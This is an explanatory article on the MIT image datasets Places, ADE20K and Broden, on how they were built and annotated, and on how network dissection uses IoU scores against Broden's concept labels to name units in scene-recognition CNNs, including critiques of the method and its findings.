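# Places, ADE20K and Broden: the labeled image datasets behind network dissection

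## The Places database and the object detectors found in scene-recognition networks

Network dissection is a method for naming the internal parts of an image-recognition network. A program finds where one part of the network responds in a photograph, compares that area with regions people have outlined and labeled, such as a lamp or a patch of grass, and picks the label whose region overlaps best. The method developed from three collections of labeled images from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Places supplied photographs for training networks, ADE20K supplied outlines of objects and their parts, and Broden combined ADE20K with other labeled collections to provide the images used in the comparison.

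The scene-recognition networks described here are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high numbers wherever the filter's pattern is present. A filter together with its map is called a unit. Because the same filter passes over the whole image, a unit tuned to vertical stripes responds to them equally well in a corner or in the middle. The patterns aren't chosen by hand but result from training, which adjusts the filters over many labeled examples until the last layer's outputs match the labels. Researchers then have to examine the units in the earlier layers to find out what they respond to. Describing units in words requires a label vocabulary, which is the list of concept names available. Researchers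 can fix this list in advance or let people describe units in their own words.

The senior researchers behind the work are Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva. Torralba is a computer vision researcher who now heads the artificial intelligence and decision-making faculty in MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department (Halpern, 2026, *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni named 2025 ACM fellows*). Oliva is a cognitive scientist who studies human vision and memory. Bolei Zhou and David Bau, then graduate students at MIT, were first authors of the main papers.

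### A list of scenes from the dictionary

Places began with a list of scene words from *SUN Database* (2010), a paper by Xiao, Hays and colleagues, including Torralba and Oliva. SUN stands for Scene UNderstanding. To work out how many kinds of place there are, the team started from 70,000 words in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, and picked out the concrete nouns that could replace "place" in "I am in a place" or "Let's go to the place". They excluded proper names such as New York, vehicles seen from outside, and words like "territory" and "workplace", which call up no particular sight. They kept buildings, although one could call a skyscraper an object, because buildings activate the areas of the human brain that process scenes. This left about 2,500 terms. After merging synonyms and splitting words that cover two different sights (a church from inside and from outside), the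 team had 899 categories. The 70,000 words were the starting pool, though some later accounts read as if they all described scenes.

To check the list, seven people recorded every half hour what kind of place they were in, for 284 hours in total. They reported 52 kinds, all of which were already on the list. The team pointed out that this supports the list's coverage of everyday places but gives little evidence about places such as cloisters and cornfields. Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014), in the journal version of *SUN Database*, raised the count to 908 and called the list a lower bound. They also conceded that it reflects a US and English-speaking view of what counts as a place. By their estimate, the same dictionary has about 27,000 words for objects, roughly ten times as many as for scenes. A few hundred names can therefore cover most scenes but not most objects.

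### How the team built Places

SUN had about 130,000 photographs, far too few to train a deep network. In 2014, in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues took SUN's list of scenes and began collecting millions of photographs for it. *Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure most fully.

The Places team first paired each scene name with 696 common English adjectives, such as "messy", "sunny" and "desolate", and searched for the combinations on Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. The adjectives increased both the number and the variety of images, since searches for "messy kitchen" and "stylish kitchen" return different results. The searches returned about 60 million color images of at least 200 by 200 pixels. The team removed duplicates within each category, including images already in SUN, so the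 two collections share no photographs.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the images. Each worker saw a definition of one category, with good and bad examples, and answered yes or no for each photograph. Experience with SUN suggested that more than half of the downloads would be wrong, so the default answer was "no" and workers pressed a key only for a true example. Each batch mixed 750 new images with 60 controls from SUN, half of them true examples of the category, and the team kept a batch only if the worker got at least 90 percent of the controls right. The accepted images went through a second pass with "yes" as the default, in which workers rejected another 25.4 percent. The team tried a third pass but dropped it because it changed too little. In 2014, after this checking, Places had 7,076,580 images in 476 categories.

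Some 53 million downloaded images still had no category. Many were good pictures of something else, such as a bedroom that had come up in a search for living rooms. To find categories for them, the team trained AlexNet, a neural network, on 1,000 images from each of the 413 categories that had enough. It classified only 32 percent of validation images correctly, which was too inaccurate to label images by itself but good enough to select candidates for people to check. For categories short of examples, the team took the images that AlexNet assigned there with a confidence above 0.8 and asked workers, as before, whether each one fit the category. This added about 3 million images.

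In the last step, the team corrected the list of categories. It merged 46 pairs of synonyms, such as "ski lodge" and "ski resort". Another 53 pairs were distinct but easily confused, such as canyon and mountain, or jacuzzi and indoor swimming pool. Asking workers about one category at a time had given unreliable answers for these pairs, so workers now saw examples of both categories and chose one, the other or neither for each image. The finished 2017 version of Places has 10,624,928 images in 434 categories.

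Most researchers use one of two subsets. Places205, from 2014, has 205 categories and about 2.4 million training images. Places365 has 365 categories, each with more than 4,000 images in the full database. Its standard version has 1.8 million training images, and a larger version, released for a competition in 2016, has 8 million. A Places-CNN is a network trained on any of these sets to name the kind of scene in a photograph.

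### Comparing Places with ImageNet and SUN

Size alone would not make Places a good training set. A hundred thousand photographs of one bedroom would be useless, as Zhou and colleagues remarked in 2014, and they devised a measure of diversity to show that they had something better. The idea is that two random pictures from a varied collection are unlikely to look alike. For two datasets A and B, with random pairs of images $a_1, a_2$ from A and $b_1, b_2$ from B, and $d$ standing for visual distance, the diversity of A relative to B is

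$$\text{Div}_B(A) = 1 - p\big(d(a_1,a_2) < d(b_1,b_2)\big).$$

Workers judged the distances between images by eye, in a comparison covering the 88 scene categories common to Places, SUN and ImageNet, a widely used collection organized mostly around objects. They saw twelve pairs of images at a time, four from each dataset, and picked the pair that looked most alike. They picked a pair from SUN in 50 percent of trials, from ImageNet in 33 percent and from Places in 17 percent. Subtracting each share from one gives relative diversities of 0.50 for SUN, 0.67 for ImageNet and 0.83 for Places. Three equally diverse datasets would each score two thirds. The scores are meaningful only for comparing these three datasets, and they predate the AlexNet step, which added 3 million images to Places. Images that a classifier picks with high confidence may well resemble the ones it was trained on, so the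 additions could be less varied than the 2014 score suggests.

A second test measured how well training on one dataset carries over to another. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset's images of the 88 scenes and tested it on all three datasets. With all available training images, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on Places | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on SUN |
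|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 54.2 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet | 44.6 | 65.6 | 62.8 |
| SUN | 37.0 | 49.2 | 63.3 |

Training on Places gave better results on SUN's test images than training on SUN did, but only because Places has more training images. With the same number of training images, the best results on each test set came from training on the dataset that test set came from.

Torralba and Efros (2011) had warned of this home advantage in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. A classifier could tell which of twelve datasets an image came from 39 percent of the time, against 8 percent by chance. The average score for recognizing cars fell from 53.4 to 27.5 percent when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. Among the causes they listed was label bias, where teams use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

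The guessing game is now somewhat less convincing as evidence. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that on large web collections a classifier can do well by using the traces that resizing leaves in images of different original resolutions. When they grouped images by content instead, the datasets became almost indistinguishable. Their experiments concern newer collections than the twelve of 2011, and they do not challenge the finding that accuracy drops between datasets.

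### Looking for objects inside a scene network

Places contains no object labels, so a Places-CNN is trained without labels for objects such as beds or their locations. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) asked in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* whether the network would learn to detect objects anyway.

The researchers studied scenes because their parts are easier to identify. If a network learns to recognize faces, it is hard to know what its intermediate units should respond to, because the visually useful parts of a face might be quite different from the parts we have names for, such as eyes and mouths. A bedroom consists of a bed, a lamp, walls and so on, loosely arranged, so units that respond to those things can be recognized if they appear. A network might also tell scenes apart by texture or overall layout, so object detectors would not necessarily appear.

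The team compared two networks that both used the AlexNet design. The Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories and classified scenes with 50.0 percent accuracy. The ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, mostly of objects.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" first tested how much of a photograph the Places-CNN needed to classify it correctly. Starting with a correctly classified photograph, the experiment repeatedly removed whichever region lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network got the answer wrong. The image just before that point held roughly the minimum the network needed. The experiment was done with automatically computed regions and then with SUN images in which people had already outlined the objects, so that the surviving objects could be counted. In bedrooms, the bed survived in 87 percent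 of cases, the wall in 28 percent and the window in 21 percent. In bookstores the bookcase survived in 96 percent, and in art galleries the paintings in 81 percent. The network's answers therefore depend heavily on particular objects, but this does not yet show that any single unit detects beds, because the evidence for a bed could be spread over many units.

To study single units, Zhou and colleagues needed to know which part of an image each unit was responding to. A unit's theoretical receptive field, the area that can influence its response at one position, follows from the network's design, but it is often far larger than the area that matters in practice. To measure that smaller area, they took the images that activated each unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each image, placing an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels in a different position in each copy. If the unit's response changed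 sharply, they concluded that the covered spot mattered. They lined up the resulting maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In pool5, the last layer that still keeps track of position, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels across and the measured one about 72. Because the measured fields were so small, they could cut out the region behind each strong response and show it to people.

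### Naming units without a dictionary

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the 60 cut-out images that most strongly activated a unit. They described what the images had in common, marked the ones that did not fit, and assigned their description to one of six groups: simple elements and colors, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. Three images that the unit did not respond to were included to catch careless workers. Workers wrote their descriptions "without being constrained to a dictionary of terms", because the team thought a list might hide interesting properties. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) later explained in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that three people described each unit. If they agreed, the most common description became the unit's name; otherwise, the team used the description whose writer was most confident.

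The vocabulary was open, so workers could name things that a list of objects would have missed, such as "horizontal lines". One weakness was that the worker who named a unit also judged which of its 60 images fitted the name, and the share that fitted was the unit's precision score. A pool5 unit named "lamps" scored 84 percent and one named "shrubs" scored 54 percent. About 60 percent of the units in each layer passed the cut-off of 75 percent. A high score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike to a person, but it doesn't measure what the unit does on the many images where it responds weakly.

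In both networks, the early layers had mostly units for colors and simple elements, and the later layers had more units for objects. The Places-CNN had more object units than the ImageNet-CNN, even though only the ImageNet-CNN was trained on object labels. The ImageNet-CNN had more units for object parts. Of the 256 pool5 units in the Places-CNN, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a different kind of lamp. In the ImageNet-CNN, whose training categories include many animals, 15 pool5 units responded to dogs.

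Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations for which objects get units, using SUN images and matching the workers' free names by hand to SUN's object categories so that they could count them. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, and 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling one kind of scene from another. This matters for everything later built on Places, because the decision about which nouns complete "I am in a place" set the distinctions the network had to draw, and those distinctions largely determined which object detectors formed.

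The SUN outlines also allowed a test that did not depend on the workers' impressions. The team measured how well a unit's active region matched the outline of the object it was named after, dividing the number of pixels the two regions share by the number covered by either. They called the performance of many units very high, but their published examples are more mixed. The scores were 24.6 percent for a bed unit, 14.6 percent for a building unit, and 3.2 percent for both the billiard table and washing machine units. The lowest score is below the 4 percent that the same group later required of a detector in its automatic method. A map of 6 by 6 numbers is too coarse to trace an outline well, which partly explains the low scores.

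The other 115 pool5 units did not detect objects. In the 2015 MIT News article *Object recognition for free*, Torralba suggested that training might have been incomplete, that the units might detect objects badly, or that "they may be detecting pieces that we don't know how to name." Alexei Efros, Torralba's co-author on dataset bias, thought the last possibility was the exciting one, because there is more to see in the world than we have words for. Without a fixed dictionary, workers are not limited to the researchers' list of terms, but they are still limited to what they can describe in English.

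The method proved too expensive. Workers named units in five layers of the Places-CNN, which have 1,376 units in total. Having three people look at 60 images for each unit takes nearly 250,000 viewings, for one network that was already small by the standards of 2015. Zhou, Bau and colleagues judged that human evaluation would not scale to larger networks such as ResNet, and some of the networks they wanted to study next would have been "cost-prohibitive under the old method", according to MIT News' *Peering into neural networks*, from 2017. Free names are also hard to compare. If one worker writes "grass" and another "lawn", somebody has to decide whether two networks have found the same thing, which is a lot of work across dozens of networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a fixed list of labeled concepts, Broden, and kept the 2015 names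 as the standard for checking the automatic ones.

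## How ADE20K was annotated and merged into Broden

Broden took all its scene names and many of its object and part names from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which one person outlined and named everything in view. Places gives each photograph a single label, such as "bedroom", whereas in ADE20K the bed, the lamp and the wall are each outlined and named. Many objects also have outlined parts, such as the shade of the lamp. Parts can have parts too, in a hierarchy of up to three levels, so a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car.

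*Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset*, a 2017 conference paper by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, presented the dataset. The team took photographs from SUN, Places and LabelMe, an online tool for outlining objects, and chose them to cover the 900 scene categories on SUN's list. They released 20,210 images for training and 2,000 for validation, and held back another 3,000 for testing. The published statistics cover the 22,210 released images. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory now offers 25,574 training images, but Broden uses the July 2016 release.

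### One annotator and a growing dictionary

A single expert annotated the ADE20K images in LabelMe, drawing a polygon around each object and typing a name. Whenever a new kind of object appeared, the annotator added a word to a dictionary and used the same word from then on. The vocabulary was open, as it was for the workers who named units in 2015, but one person controlled it. Most earlier collections of outlined objects began with a list of classes. COCO, a widely used one, had 91, and anything else in a photograph went unlabeled. A list made in advance doesn't work if the goal is to label everything, because new kinds of object keep turning up.

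The annotator outlined whole objects, including portions hidden behind other things, so the polygons overlap. To compare the polygons with a unit's response, a program needs segmentation masks, the sets of pixels that carry each label. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* how they decided which object is in front. Backgrounds such as sky and wall go at the back. If one polygon lies entirely inside another, the inner one goes in front. If two overlap only partly, the one with more of its corner points in the shared area goes in front. Parts never hide the object they belong to, so a pixel on a wheel still counts as part of the car.

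The released images have 434,826 outlined objects, including shapeless things such as grass and sky, with 2,693 names. They also have 175,961 outlined parts with 476 names. An average image contains about 20 objects of 10 kinds, compared with 3.5 kinds in COCO. The part labels are less complete than the object labels. The annotator outlined every part only in the validation images, so a wheel in a training image may be unlabeled, and a program may treat it as not a wheel.

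Most of the 2,693 names are rare. Only 270 have more than 100 outlined examples, and 68 have more than 1,000. The list was still growing when the team published it, by about one new object class for every 300 outlined objects, or one for every 15 images. Anyone who wants a fixed list therefore has to choose a cutoff.

Zhou and colleagues made one such cut themselves, for a competition in labeling every pixel of a scene. They ranked the classes by how many pixels they cover and kept the top 150. People often mean this 150-class version when they refer to ADE20K. *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019), for example, describes ADE20K as a benchmark with 150 categories. These categories account for 92.75 percent of all pixels, and two thirds of those belong to 35 shapeless classes such as wall, sky and road. The other 2,500 or so names share the remaining 7.25 percent. Broden started from the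 full vocabulary rather than this short list.

### How consistent the labels are

To measure how consistently one person labels, the team picked 61 validation images at random and had the annotator label them again six months later. On average, 82.4 percent of the pixels got the same label both times. For comparison, giving every image the same labels, with sky at the top, then wall, then building, then floor, gets 20.9 percent of pixels right. The team also gave 20 images to two outside annotators with labeling experience. One disagreed with the original annotator on 58.5 percent of pixels and the other on 75 percent.

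Zhou and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. The table shows the percentage of pixels affected by each cause. The figures for outside annotators are from the one whose annotations were closer to the expert's.

| Cause of disagreement | Expert after six months, mean | Expert after six months, median | Outside annotator, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn differently | 5.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
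| Different name | 6.0 | 0.3 | 14.9 |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9 | 2.6 | 35.8 |

The expert's naming errors have a high mean but a very low median, because the annotator renamed almost nothing in at least half the images and a large surface in a few. In one photograph the annotator wrote "snow" the first time and "ground" the second, and agreement dropped to 60.2 percent. The score counts pixels, so it is a poor measure of how consistently the annotator named small objects. Walls, buildings, floors and sky cover more than 40 percent of the labeled area, and objects such as vases and microwaves only 0.03 percent, so renaming every vase between the two sessions would hardly have changed the score.

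Most of the disagreement between the outside annotators and the expert came from objects the outsiders didn't label, rather than from different names for the same object. The outsiders drew an average of 16 outlines per image and the expert drew 29, so the expert's main advantage was thoroughness. Names still differed on 14.9 percent of pixels, about two and a half times the expert's own rate, though the comparison with outsiders used fewer images. The team also used the expert's labels as the standard, so every difference counted as the outsider's error, even if the outsider had picked the better word.

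The ADE20K papers don't name their annotator. One of their co-authors, Adela Barriuso, had earlier labeled images for SUN with the same tool, and her notes show the kinds of decisions the work involves. According to *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012), she ran a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca and labeled more than 250,000 objects between customers. English was not her first language, so she wrote down every word she used in notebooks, sorted by topic, and looked words up so that she always gave the same thing the same name. Two Spanish words both translated to "screen", which she was already using for computers, so she used "folding screen" and "shower screen" instead.

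Many of her rules could have been different. She labeled flowers in a pot "plant" but cut flowers in a jar "flowers", a decision she called arbitrary. She labeled a window completely covered by a curtain "curtain". A cake in a transparent container was labeled "container", because she didn't label things behind glass. She tended to skip photographs full of objects she couldn't name, such as those of laboratories, which she admitted was a bad thing to do.

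For dissection, an arbitrary rule that one person always follows is better than several rules that different people follow some of the time. If every potted flower is labeled "plant", a unit that responds to houseplants has a consistent label to match. But the rule can lower the score of a unit that responds to things the rule puts in separate categories. If ADE20K's annotator followed Barriuso's rule about flowers, a unit that responded to blossoms wherever they were would match neither "plant" nor "flowers" well, and its low score would come from the rule rather than from any vagueness in the unit. Having the same person repeat the work can't expose this problem, because the same rule applies both times.

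Relying on one person doesn't guarantee tidy names either. Barriuso did much of the labeling for SUN, yet Zhou and colleagues described SUN's object labels as noisy. They counted 4,479 object names in 16,873 SUN images. ADE20K has far fewer names in more images.

### Building Broden

ADE20K doesn't label the colors and textures that early layers mostly respond to, and no existing dataset covered everything from colors to scenes. Bau and colleagues therefore combined several datasets into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". They used it as their probe dataset, the labeled images on which they tested each network's units. Broden has more than 60,000 images, according to *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019).

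ADE20K supplied Broden with labels for scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more objects and backgrounds, and Pascal-Part added more parts. Both use photographs from an older object-recognition competition. OpenSurfaces contributed materials, such as stone and plastic, and the Describable Textures Dataset contributed textures, such as "chequered".

The color labels needed no annotators. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released gives each pixel one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. It picks the most likely name for the pixel's mix of red, green and blue, using a table of probabilities that other researchers had built from Google Images. Because the code labels each pixel separately, a white wall in shadow can be labeled grey.

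Object, part and material labels cover outlined regions of an image, although the OpenSurfaces annotators left some surfaces in each photograph unmarked. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, so every pixel in a photograph of a bedroom counts as "bedroom", whatever object it shows.

After combining the images, Bau and colleagues merged the labels so that each class corresponded to an English word. They merged labels that shared a synonym, such as the cat labels from ADE20K and the Pascal collections, but ignored 29 synonyms that were too general. "Machine", for example, can mean a car, but ADE20K also has a class called "machine", and merging the two would have mixed cars with other equipment. They also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", and then removed every label with fewer than 10 images.

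In their example, a pixel on a black cat might have the label "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part. In Broden, the same pixel has three labels: "cat" and "leg", which also label cats and legs from the other collections, and "black", from the color table. The rules drop the words "left" and "front", so Broden can't show that a unit responds only to front legs.

Merging by word also combines the legs of animals with the legs of tables and chairs, which ADE20K labels "legs" too. A unit that responds only to animal legs therefore has to match a label that also covers furniture. On the ADE20K website, MIT CSAIL similarly warns that the door of a car looks different from the door of a cabinet.

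The finished dataset has six categories of label.

| Category | Labels | Source | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Color | 11 | Computed | 59,250 |

These rows add up to 1,376 labels, but Bau and colleagues refer to 1,197 concepts, and Zhou and colleagues repeat that total beside the same table in the extended version of the paper. Neither paper explains the difference of 179. Some words may appear in two rows but count only once in the total, since a "door" can be an object in a room or a part of a car, but this is a guess.

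The number of images per label varies widely. Nearly every image in Broden contains nearly every color, whereas the average scene label has 38 images. With 468 scene labels, that comes to about 17,800 images, which suggests that around a fifth of ADE20K's images have no scene label in Broden. Label quality also varies, and later users of Broden have reported incorrect labels.

### How much of the list comes from ADE20K

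Scenes, objects and parts make up 1,286 of the 1,376 labels in the table. ADE20K is the only source for scenes and one of two sources for objects and parts. Its share of the parts must be large, because Zhou and colleagues counted only 40 distinct kinds of part in the Pascal collections. One annotator's choice of words therefore affects most of Broden's label set, even though ADE20K provides well under half of the images.

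Places and ADE20K both follow SUN's list of scenes and share some photographs, so a network trained on Places has learned to distinguish many of the scenes labeled in Broden, perhaps from some of the same photographs. This gives it an advantage over a network trained on ImageNet when the two are compared by how many scenes their units match.

Requiring at least 10 images per label also had a large effect. ADE20K has 2,693 object names, while Broden has 584, even with the additions from Pascal-Context. Merging synonyms explains some of the drop, but removing rare names probably explains most of it. The number of scene classes fell to 468 from the 1,055 that *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* reports for ADE20K. ADE20K's annotator could always add new names, but Broden's list was fixed, so a unit that responded to something too rare to be included had no correct label available.

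Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) revised Broden in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* because they found its classes too unbalanced for training networks to label images. They applied stricter thresholds, keeping an object only if it appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels in total, and a part only if it appeared in at least 20 images. They also merged some materials, such as concrete with stone, removed objects and parts that didn't fit together, and replaced ADE20K's scene names with the 365 from Places. Their version, Broden+, has 57,095 images, including 22,210 from ADE20K. It has 335 objects compared with Broden's 584, 152 parts compared with 234, and 26 materials compared with 32.

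## How units are scored against Broden, and what the scores showed

Network dissection scores each unit by checking how well its strongest responses outline each of Broden's 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues treated every unit as if it were a program for marking one kind of thing in a picture. The method only runs images through the network and records the responses, so the network needs no further training.

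### From activation map to label

For each unit, the procedure has six steps.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Pool all the numbers in those maps and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the segmentation masks, filling in the values between the original points.
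4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the unit's mask with each concept's mask over the whole dataset, using intersection over union (IoU), the pixels two masks share divided by the pixels covered by either.
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

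The threshold is strict. An activation map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 numbers, so 0.5 percent is less than one position per image on average. A lamp unit might exceed its threshold at several positions in a photograph of a lamp and nowhere in most other photographs.

Write $M_k(x)$ for the mask of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ for the mask of concept $c$. The score is

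$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. The program adds up the pixels from all images before it divides, so a unit loses credit for responding in images that don't contain the concept at all.

The sums include only images that have at least one label from the same category as the concept. For "lamp", those are images with object labels, and for "chequered", images with texture labels. Without this rule, a unit that detects chequered patterns would score lower for responding to a chequered tablecloth in a dining room photo that has no texture labels.

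IoU penalizes labels that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. They imagine six animal pictures, three showing dogs or cats. If the score were the share of the unit's pictures that fit the label, "pet" and "animal" would both score 1. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

They then tested 18 measures by randomly deleting or adding concept labels, which ought to lower the score of a correct explanation. IoU was one of only five that passed both tests. But on units whose function was already known, the correlation between activations and concept labels identified the right explanations more reliably than IoU. The researchers suggest that turning activations into a yes-or-no mask throws away useful information.

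### What happens when a label is missing

Suppose a unit's mask covers 60,000 pixels in the counted images, lamps cover 40,000, and they overlap on 8,000. Together they cover 60,000 + 40,000 − 8,000 = 92,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000/92,000, or 0.087. The unit counts as a lamp detector, even though 52,000 of the 60,000 pixels in its mask aren't on lamps.

If "lamp" were removed from the list of concepts, the unit would respond exactly as before, but its best label would be "table", which covers 100,000 pixels and shares 5,000 with the unit. The IoU would be 5,000/155,000, or 0.032, and the unit would count as uninterpretable. With an overlap of 7,000 pixels, it would score 0.046 and count as a table detector.

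Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit won't score well if it matches a concept missing from Broden. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear pattern or that Broden has no label for its pattern.

### Concepts too large or too small to match

A label can be on the list even though no unit could score high enough to match it. The limits below are calculated from the two thresholds and are not results from the dissection papers.

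For a mask and a concept of fixed sizes, the IoU is highest when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger, and it then equals the smaller area divided by the larger. If a unit's mask covers 0.5 percent of the counted pixels, a concept larger than the mask can therefore score above 0.04 only if it covers less than 12.5 percent of the pixels, and a smaller concept only if it covers more than 0.02 percent.

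Within these limits, some concepts are still much harder to match than others.

| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | Part of the unit's mask that must be on the concept to reach 0.04 | Part of the concept that the mask must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.06 | 4% | 68% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

Objects such as vases and microwaves in ADE20K are roughly the size shown in the first row. A vase unit would have to cover about two thirds of all vase pixels to count as a detector, whereas a unit for a mid-sized concept could pass with 92 percent of its mask outside the concept. Colors are near the other end of the table. Each pixel has one of eleven color names, so the average color covers about 9 percent of the pixels, and a unit for it can't score above 0.055.

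The limits are approximate when only some of the images count toward a score. Broden has at most about 6,600 texture images, roughly a tenth of the total. If a unit exceeded its threshold only in those images, its mask would cover about 5 percent of their area instead of 0.5 percent. The upper limit would then disappear, and the lower one would rise to 0.2 percent. Texture and object scores are therefore not quite on the same scale, even within one network.

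In the extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions above the threshold from 0.25 to 4 percent. With a stricter threshold than 0.5 percent, the method missed some objects. With a looser one, it labeled more units as colors, textures and large regions. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown". Part of this shift follows from the size limit, since a mask that covers 4 percent of the pixels can score up to 0.44 on an average color. Both labels for the horse unit may be accurate, since "horse" may describe its strongest responses and "brown" a wider range of them.

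### Is "detector" the right word?

The published examples score well above 0.04 but far below a perfect match. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show ResNet units with an IoU of 0.293 for trains, 0.216 for dogs and 0.142 for houses, while the best house unit in VGG scores 0.070. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and objects that the dissection paper doesn't explain it. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. This strongly supports the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a unit that scores 0.05 detects anything.

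In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs ...?*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units with high dissection scores are object detectors. They took the units with the highest scores for "bus" in three networks and measured their responses to ImageNet photographs, which include three categories of bus. Buses activated the units more than other things did on average, but many other images activated them just as strongly. For one unit, none of the 60 most activating images came from a bus category. Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they granted that how selective a "detector" must be is partly a question of terminology.

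Their test measures whether a unit can tell bus photographs from other photographs, while dissection measures whether its strongest responses fall on bus pixels more than on any other concept. A unit that responds to something buses share with other objects, such as rows of windows, can pass the second test and fail the first. A dissection label is therefore better read as the closest available description than as proof that the unit recognizes the object.

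IoU can also miss a connection that is obvious from the images. In one example from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), "ocean" had an IoU of zero for a unit, yet ocean scenes were among the images that activated it most. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) both still use IoU to match units with combinations of concepts, such as "(cat or car) and white".

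### What the 2017 comparisons found

Bau and colleagues used dissection to compare networks of the time, mostly at the last convolutional layer. Their main measure was the number of unique detectors, which counts each concept once however many units match it, so fifteen dog units add one to the total.

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Among network designs, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggested that deeper designs allow more interpretable units, and that training on scenes encourages object detectors because a scene contains many objects.

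The ranking of designs partly reflects how many units each layer has, so the raw number of unique detectors is a poor way to compare designs of different sizes. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, which gives ResNet eight times as many chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the layers after it. The new network had many more unique detectors but classified scenes about as accurately as before. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

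Another comparison covered self-supervised networks, which learn from images or video without human labels. For example, one network put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, and another predicted the sound that went with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add color to colorless photographs had almost no color units, which is a useful check on the method because a network that never receives color as input shouldn't have units that respond to it.

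Bau and colleagues also followed one Places network through training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images.

Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it on Places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same label. Among the rest, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which often appear in Places categories such as "pasture". Broden's labels were the same before and after, so these changes came from the network.

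### Rotating the units

Broden has nearly 1,200 concepts, so almost any pattern of responses might match one of them. Earlier research had also found that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, researchers would learn little about a particular unit from its label.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Each unit produces one number at each position in an image. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the 256 numbers at each position with 256 weighted sums of them. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can still give the same answers.

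The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors than the unrotated one, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a Places network on rotated and unrotated versions of the same units. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

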